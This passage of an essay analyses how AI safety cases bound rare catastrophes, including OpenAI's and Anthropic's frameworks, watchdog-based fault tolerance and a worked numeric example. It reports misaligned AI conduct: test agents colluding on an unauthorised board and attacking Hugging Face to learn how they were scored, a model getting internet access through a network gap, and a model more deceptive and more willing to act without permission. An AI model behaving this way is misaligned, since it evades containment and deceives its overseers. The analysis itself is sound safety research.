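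In another of Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio's examples, Suzy makes a million deductions in a row, each with a one-in-a-million chance that she will make a mistake without noticing. If the chances are independent, she has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. Suppose she makes none. If a correct deduction from something you know always gives you knowledge, she knows her conclusion. John can't follow the deductions, but he knows the odds and overhears the conclusion. He does not seem to know that it is true, although his belief is true in exactly the same possibilities as hers. A board that receives only the conclusion of a long safety argument is in John's position. Even if every step is correct, the board has to judge the conclusion by the chance that at least one step is wrong.

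Bacon, in *Giving Your Knowledge Half a Chance*, raises a difficulty for anyone who claims to know that an improbable combination will not occur. He imagines 1,000 fair coins on different planets and supposes that you know they won't all land heads. He thinks we must be able to know such things, or we could never learn from experience. If you saw a coin land heads 1,000 times, you would conclude that it had two heads, but you could not know this unless you could rule out a fair coin landing heads 1,000 times. But once you rule out one sequence, the coins are no longer independent given what you know.

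Tossing three fair coins gives eight equally likely sequences, and ruling out three heads leaves seven. The chance that the first coin lands heads then falls from one half to three-sevenths. If the first two coins land heads, the third is certain to land tails, even if it is too far away for the others to affect it.

The same thing happens if developers assume that three safeguards will never all fail and calculate using only the remaining possibilities. If two safeguards then fail, the calculation implies that the third is certain to hold. In practice, two failures suggest a common cause, so the developers should be less confident in the third safeguard than they were before. Developers who rule out a combination of failures should therefore stop relying on that assumption once some of those failures have occurred.

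### When a dismissal survives

Developers can safely dismiss a large group of outcomes if the same known obstacle stands in the way of all of them. Suppose an analyst lists 10,000 ways for a model to copy its weights to an outside computer, and every one of them needs a connection to an outside network. Let $F$ mean that there is a connection after all. None of the outcomes can happen without $F$, so

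$$P(A_1\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }A_{10{,}000})\le P(F).$$

If the chance that the developers have overlooked a connection is one in a million, the whole group has a probability of at most one in a million. Adding another 10,000 stories would not raise that limit if they also required a connection. Here the outcomes share a cause, which helps the developers because they have firm grounds for thinking that the cause is absent.

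For an outcome to stay far-fetched, the obstacle to it must also survive repeated use. A model that has never learned any chemistry does not learn it because a billion people ask. In the earlier example, its chance of stumbling on correct instructions was one in $10^{1000}$. A trillion attempts would raise this only to about one in $10^{988}$, and the outcome would stay far-fetched at any scale of use people could reach. But if a model knows the instructions and nearly always refuses to give them, every conversation is another chance for it to give them.

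Developers cannot dismiss a set of scenarios if their only reason for removing each one was its low probability, because those probabilities still add up. They may also be wrong to dismiss the set if a separate obstacle blocks each scenario, because safety then depends on every obstacle holding, as the roof depends on all 20 supports. Attackers increase the risk because they can search for a gap. If 10,000 different prompts each have an independent one-in-100,000 chance of getting past a model's safeguards, the chance that at least one works is about 9.5%, and an attacker who can try them all will find it. For a determined attacker, the relevant probability is therefore the chance that any gap exists, rather than the chance that a given attempt finds one.

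Finally, a dismissal can stop being justified. Lundgren and Stefánsson mention that a pandemic like COVID-19 was abnormal when it happened and has since become normal. If one outcome in a dismissed group occurs, developers have to ask whether the obstacle that failed was also preventing the others.

### Do far-fetched outcomes need a bound as well?

Suppose developers have excluded forty outcomes as far-fetched, each for a good and separate reason. Someone who accepts Williamson's view might say that the developers have no combined risk left to bound, because if they know that each outcome will not happen, they also know that none of the forty will.

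The trouble is that they may be mistaken about some of their reasons, and they can't tell which. If each reason has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 4%. Suppose that a wrong reason would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The exclusions together then contribute up to

$$40\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{25{,}000}.$$

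Each exclusion contributes a risk of only one in a million, which few reviewers would question. But if the safety case's limit on overall risk is one in 100,000, the exclusions add up to four times that limit, so they alone could push the risk above it.

The division objection applies to a threshold for each item, but not to this sum, because the developers are adding up doubts about their reasons for excluding outcomes. If they split one excluded outcome into a thousand stories and exclude them all for the same reason, they still have only one doubt to count. If they split the reason itself into parts, they must split the doubt too, and the sum stays the same.

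A more serious objection is that nobody knows whether the chance of a mistake is one in 1,000 or one in 50, so any figure will be rough, and a precise-looking one may give false comfort. Another worry is that if every exclusion needs a probability, excluding an outcome is no different from bounding it. But the developers don't have to estimate how often each far-fetched outcome occurs, which is usually impossible. They have to make one allowance for the whole group, based on how many separate reasons they rely on and how often reasons of that kind have been wrong.

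Far-fetched outcomes need a numerical bound on their combined probability, at least in a safety case that states an overall level of risk. The bound can be crude. If one well-tested obstacle stands in the way of all of them, the bound is the chance that the obstacle is missing. If the developers dismiss the outcomes for forty unrelated reasons and cannot say even roughly how reliable those reasons are, they have no basis for claiming that the total is small.

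## How do current AI safety cases handle rare catastrophes?

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly stated their limits on catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures less than once in a billion flight hours, whereas an AI company promises to make a risk "acceptable" and then judges for itself whether it has. After AI agents in one of its own evaluations broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI began to require more evidence before training its models. Senior leaders still make the final decision, and any one of them can stop a training run.

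### Limits in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In April 2025, the company tracked biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it.

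The word "plausible" limits which risks the company must track, because it can leave out implausible ones. "Sufficiently minimize" sets a limit on risk without giving a figure. A reviewer cannot tell from either phrase how much evidence is enough, and "implausible" could mean either very improbable or far-fetched. Requiring a risk to be measurable is awkward for tail risks, since being unable to measure a danger does not make it smaller.

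OpenAI kept a second list of capabilities that could cause severe harm but did not yet meet all five criteria. The list included long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. The company said it was developing threat models for these capabilities, but they did not yet trigger the rule about safeguards.

Anthropic's policy had a similar standard in 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of AI companies' commitments that year, quotes Anthropic's promise to write an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The case would identify "the most immediate and relevant risks" and explain how the company had reduced them "to acceptable levels". Anthropic could leave out a rare catastrophe when identifying these risks, because an enormous risk may not be immediate. The company has since rewritten the policy around documents it calls Risk Reports.

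Anthropic's hypothetical safety cases from 2024 started from the more cautious assumption that developers could not rule out a model's ability to cause a catastrophe. The developers therefore had to argue that the model was safe without assuming that it lacked this ability.

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have written templates for safety cases. Feakins and colleagues criticize one template for resting the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The missing argument matters especially for rare outcomes, because test results can support the claim that attacks rarely succeed, but "no risk" requires a reason why they could never succeed.

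| Standard | Type of claim | Can a reviewer add it to other risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Below a threshold such as 0.1% per deployment (Clymer and colleagues) | Numerical bound | Yes |
| Only "plausible" risks count (OpenAI) | Exclusion of the rest | No, the rest count as zero |
| "Sufficiently minimize" (OpenAI) | Bound in words | No |
| "Acceptable levels" (Anthropic's 2025 policy) | Bound in words | No |
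| "No risk" (AI Security Institute template) | Exclusion | No, it counts as zero |

A company can "sufficiently minimize" each of three risks without showing that their combined risk is small enough. Clymer and colleagues make it optional to combine the probabilities into an overall figure.

Regulators are adding requirements of their own. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers released models and some that only employees use, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

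### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success as it practises tasks.) Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI describes as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

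*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, reports that OpenAI wants a safety case to cover the training that makes the model behave well, the containment that keeps it away from outside systems, and the monitoring that catches misbehaviour. A second member of staff then looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each has a veto. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI should immediately begin pausing the affected runs.

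卜 mentions deadlines for answering alerts but no maximum probability of catastrophe. The monitoring also aims to catch *known* kinds of misbehaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, notes that the guidelines have a heading on "residual risk completeness" but still worries about a method that works by listing risks. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

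His most useful suggestion is to count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. The close-shave principle supports this. If a model tried to escape and one safeguard stopped it, escape was not far-fetched, and a log that recorded only successful escapes would not show this.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model by employees or customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews for these later stages, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and reach.

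In its best-known decision under the stricter regime, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to the report that thezvi quotes, it was more deceptive about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without permission. The decision did not depend on a probability of catastrophe. Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier than estimating a tail risk, but it is only reassuring if the predecessor was safe enough.

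Outsiders will check some of the underlying claims. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not draw out subversion.
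- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Anybody monitoring a model could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The first claim could support excluding an outcome, since a model with no incentive to subvert its developers would lack one of the outcome's usual causes. The second and third concern a clean record, which can support only a modest bound because testing alone cannot establish very low probabilities. The fourth would make developers more likely to get a warning. Apollo will publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

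OpenAI's leaders also propose industry-wide rules that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. This kind of threshold determines when a company must show that its safeguards are adequate, but not how improbable a catastrophe must be. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, which come from the company's internal code.

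### Letting single systems fail

Clymer and colleagues see rare failures as a fundamental barrier to showing that every AI system in a large population will always behave safely. So they drop that claim. They argue instead that one system can misbehave without causing a catastrophe, as long as others keep it in check. Engineers call this fault tolerance. The argument has three steps:

1. Arrange the systems so that several would have to misbehave together to cause a catastrophe. For instance, two "watchdog" models might check everything that a third model does.
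2. Measure how often each system misbehaves by itself, and show that these separate failures are very unlikely to coincide.
3. List everything that could make several systems misbehave at once, and argue that each cause is unlikely.

Their illustrative list has three causes besides similar training data and a malicious prompt that affects every model. The model being checked may find a way to fool all the watchdogs. Somebody may have tampered with the training so that all the models respond to a hidden trigger. The models may also only be pretending to be safe until they have a good chance of defecting together.

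Developers can address most of these causes by training the watchdogs on different data and testing whether their mistakes still coincide, filtering the training data, and limiting how often users can retry a blocked request. Clymer and colleagues expect pretence to be the hardest cause to rule out, and think some of the arguments would take years of research.

The argument does not assume that failures are independent. It separates the independent failures from the rest, and treats the rest as a finite list. Suppose that each of three models misbehaves independently in one task in 1,000, and that a common cause makes all three misbehave with probability $q$. The chance of a joint failure is roughly

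$$q+\left(\frac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^3=q+10^{-9}.$$

If $q$ is one in a million, almost all the risk comes from the common cause, and the second step has dealt with only a thousandth of the total risk. Measuring the models one at a time would not reveal this. Even a million tasks without a joint failure would show only that the joint failure rate is below about three in a million, at 95% confidence. The argument's strength therefore depends almost entirely on whether the list in the third step is complete.

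Clymer and colleagues concede that their list is probably incomplete. They rate the maximum strength of such arguments as moderate, and find the arrangement with two watchdog models "particularly dubious" because all three models share so many inputs. They also restrict the argument to settings not too different from the test settings. A gradual release helps with separate failures because developers can see the rate rising, but joint failures may come without warning.

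A footnote in their paper shows how easily a common cause can be left out. Their list omits an ordinary random input that upsets all the models because the models' weights are correlated. They say they expect this to be easy to rule out by training the models to behave differently from one another. That may be right, but it is only a prediction about future evidence.

OpenAI now relies on fault tolerance too, with several layers of protection so that "if one layer fails, others help prevent harm". These layers include sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), monitoring and the model's own alignment. They differ more than three copies of a model do, so there is more reason to expect them to fail separately. But a sufficiently capable model could cause them all to fail.

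The layers also have to work quickly. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a serious alert might be genuine and staff cannot resolve it within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. A later system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The order itself may therefore take an hour to come, so anyone who claims single failures are tolerable has to show that a model could not do catastrophic damage in that time.

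### Putting the system on trial

Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write a "risk case" that identifies what is missing from the list on which the safety case depends. The two sides would respond to each other over several rounds, partly in person, and a regulator would read both cases before deciding. They point to the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts deliberate largely in public and vote. They also want regulators to fund the risk case, so that it gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

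The term "risk case" comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He wanted risk cases to replace safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that Clymer and colleagues use them as a supplement and discuss them only briefly, even though Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. The ministry's reasons are worth finding out, but its rejection does not by itself show that an opponent would be useless in AI, where developers have much less experience of what can go wrong.

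Rare catastrophes pose a different problem because an opponent can invent far-fetched scenarios faster than anyone can answer them, so developers who had to refute every one would never finish. OpenAI's dissent report reduces this problem because its author is asked to assess the risk as well as list gaps. However, that author works for the company that wants to train the model, whereas the opponents Clymer and colleagues have in mind would be independent.

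### A limit for a company's whole life

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a much stricter standard. A company would have to show that its chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its entire lifetime is below 0.25%.

A lifetime limit prevents a company from repeatedly taking risks that would each be acceptable alone. A company that ran three deployments, each at Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1%, would take a total risk of about 0.3%, which exceeds Greenblatt's limit of 0.25%. If it expected to make 50 deployments and divided that limit equally, each could have a risk of at most one in 20,000. Even a total risk of 0.25% would mean 20 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive.

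Greenblatt doubts that companies will meet such a standard. Feakins and colleagues report that he also thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how people weigh evidence, and that he would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. A team whose job is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for evidence that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, which engineers collect throughout development. They see Greenblatt's complaint as a version of their field's old worry about "paper safety", where the document is only a formality for approving a decision. But describing how people should write safety cases doesn't answer Greenblatt's doubt that companies will write them that way.

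### The safety engineers' critique

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes how AI researchers justify using safety cases. The researchers point out that the nuclear and aviation industries already use the method. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification works only if AI researchers also adopt the practices that made safety cases useful in those industries.

Current AI safety cases lack risk management throughout a system's life. In this practice, engineers first identify hazards and remove those they can. They make the remaining hazards less likely or less harmful, and record whatever risk is left. A named "risk owner" must then accept this residual risk or spend more to reduce it.

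This would improve on a safety case that omits an unlikely outcome, because a named person would have to accept the outcome in writing. But Feakins and colleagues' own example shows how hard it is to account for a tail risk. In it, a model has learned about dangerous weapons from its training data. Developers cannot remove all of this material, so they train the model to refuse harmful requests, then train it further because the first round was imperfect. The risk owner then accepts that the model may have become more sycophantic. But nobody estimates how often the model still gives harmful answers, which is the tail risk, and nobody accepts responsibility for it.

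Another of their examples is scheming, which OpenAI and Apollo Research reported reducing from over 10% to under 1% with a new training method. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. The 1% is a rate of bad behaviour in tests, not a probability of catastrophe. Before accepting it, the risk owner would need to know how often scheming leads to serious harm and how many times the model will have the opportunity to scheme.

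Their discussion of what counts as a hazard is more convincing. They ask whether a model that pursues a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it causes billions of dollars of damage. Developers who record only catastrophes will miss the smaller failures that precede them, as the American nuclear industry largely did with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

OpenAI's guidelines address part of the critique by requiring a safety argument before and during training, not just before release. Another part may still apply to them, because Feakins and colleagues oppose writing a separate safety case for each stage when decisions at one stage affect the others. A reviewer who sees only the case for a training run cannot tell whether it relies on safeguards that the company will remove at release.

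Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, and they use qualitative arguments in their example. This is understandable, but it leaves them with the same problem as the AI companies. Without at least rough figures, nobody can say whether many small residual risks add up to an unacceptable one.

### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that the attack probably came from its own agents, which were taking part in a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI explained this conclusion in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August.

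The same month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

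The incident was not a catastrophe by OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it tests several judgements that safety cases commonly rely on.

The first exclusion is that a sandbox keeps a model away from the outside world, which looks strong because it relies on a specific obstacle. OpenAI has since written that the incident "showed why we should not rely on sandboxing alone" for highly capable models, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. According to IT之家, containment failed again on 20 September, when a model in training got limited internet access through a gap in the network controls, and OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

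If somebody had claimed after July that the improved containment had a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in any week, that would have implied about a one-in-1,000 chance of another failure within ten weeks. The second failure after ten weeks makes a much higher failure rate far more plausible, though it does not disprove the claim. A safety case that excludes escape because "the model has no connection" now needs an explanation of why its own containment is better.

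Safety cases also tend to assume that separate agents fail independently. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of joining the attack, about 12 would have joined, and the chance of 700 joining would have been effectively zero. The agents were working on the same kind of test, had similar reasons to want information about the scoring, and could communicate, so they shared at least three possible causes of failure. Engineers had intended to prevent communication by isolating the agents from one another. OpenAI's teams now test whether models can communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

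Clymer and colleagues had anticipated the general pattern when they warned about simultaneous attacks and pooled knowledge. The incident makes one of their intuitions less reliable, namely that AI systems keeping one another in check would not suddenly defect together unless they had a hidden willingness to do so. It does not refute that intuition, because nobody had set up these agents to check one another. METR's explanation for the joint failure does not require a long-standing plan, only many agents with the ordinary aim of trying to find out how a program would score them.

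Some capability judgements have also gone out of date. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AI systems of the time seemed "utterly incapable" of unacceptable outcomes in any environment where they could plausibly end up. That was reasonable for those models, but an inability argument written for one model is no reason to exclude the same outcome for its successors. Clymer and colleagues also recommended that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds.

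In its 2025 list, OpenAI also named undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy among the possible sources of severe harm that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The incident shows that putting a danger on a research list provides little protection against it.

The delay in identifying the attackers also matters, because fault tolerance requires somebody to notice the first failures and respond before there are more. The attack began nine days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were responsible. The 30-minute targets the company announced in August are an attempt to make such a quick response realistic.

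### A worked safety case

Suppose a company wants to offer an AI assistant to 20,000 professional chemists for one year. The assistant helps them read papers and calculate quantities, sometimes for large industrial plants. It runs on servers that should exchange only chat messages with the outside world. A filter checks its answers, and a small separate program sorts incoming messages into 12 categories. The company defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and allows a total probability of one in 20,000, or 50 in a million, for the year. All the figures are invented.

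| Threat model | Kind | Upper bound for the year |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw turns a refusal into weapons instructions | Lottery-style | 1 in a million |
| A random slip in a quantity causes an accident at a plant | Lottery-style | 2 in a million |
| A malicious customer gets past the safeguards | Ordinary | 10 in a million |
| Outsiders steal the model and misuse it | Ordinary | 20 in a million |
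| The assistant escapes from its servers | Ordinary, after review | 5 in a million |
| The sorting program writes weapons instructions | Far-fetched | 1 in a million, as an allowance for error |

The assistant refused 300,000 dangerous test requests without a failure, so the company puts the assistant's failure rate below one in 100,000. The company expects 1,000 such requests in the year, which gives at most a one-in-100 chance of a harmful answer. The filter misses one harmful answer in 100, and experts think that at most one in 100 of those that get through would lead to a catastrophe. Multiplying these three probabilities gives at most a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that year.

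For quantities, the company checked 300,000 calculations and found no dangerous slips. It expects the assistant to do 200,000 calculations for large plants and make at most two dangerous slips. The plants' engineers should miss one slip in 1,000, and one missed slip in 1,000 might kill 1,000 people. These estimates put the chance of such a disaster at two in a million. Neither outcome is far-fetched, because a different random number would be enough to start either one.

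The ordinary risks are misuse and theft. For misuse, the company estimates a one-in-100 chance that a customer seriously tries to build a weapon, a one-in-10 chance that such a person gets past the safeguards, and a one-in-100 chance that the attempt then succeeds. For theft, it relies on a security audit's estimate of a one-in-200 chance, and on experts' estimate that one theft in 250 would end in a catastrophe.

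The safety case's first draft ruled out an escape by the assistant as far-fetched because the servers had no outside connection. A reviewer cited OpenAI's two containment failures and asked for an upper limit on the risk. The company now allows for a one-in-20 chance that a gap opens during the year, a one-in-10 chance that the assistant uses it, and a one-in-1,000 chance that this leads to a catastrophe.

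The sorting program can only output a number from 1 to 12, so it could not write instructions for a weapon unless somebody replaced it with a different program. The company therefore excludes this far-fetched outcome, but allows a one-in-1,000 chance that its reason for doing so is mistaken and, if it is, a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe.

The total is at most

$$(1+2+10+20+5+1)\times10^{-6}=39\times10^{-6},$$

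or about one in 26,000. The sum is an upper limit even if the six risks overlap, provided that each bound is correct. On paper, the company has met its limit with 11 in a million to spare.

The company has not shown that the six threat models cover every route to a catastrophe, and a single omitted risk of 12 in a million would put the total over the limit. Each row also includes an expert's guess about how often a failure would end in mass death. If the true figures were all 30% higher than these guesses, the total would be about 51 in a million, also over the limit. The two test records support their limits only at 95% confidence, and real requests may differ from the test requests.

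The risk in the second row depends on people at the plants checking the assistant's calculations independently. If busy engineers ask the same assistant to check its own work, they might miss one slip in 10 instead of one in 1,000. The risk would then rise from 2 to 200 in a million, which is four times the limit for the entire deployment. The company could test this before release by giving engineers deliberately faulty calculations and counting how many they catch.

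The whole argument may also contain a mistake. If the company is 95% confident in it, and a mistake would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total becomes

$$0.95\times39\times10^{-6}+0.05\times10^{-3}\approx87\times10^{-6}.$$

This is well above the limit. More tests of the assistant's refusals would barely reduce the risk, because most of it now comes from doubt about the argument. The company would need a second argument that does not depend on the first, or a reason to think that a mistake would be less dangerous than it assumed.
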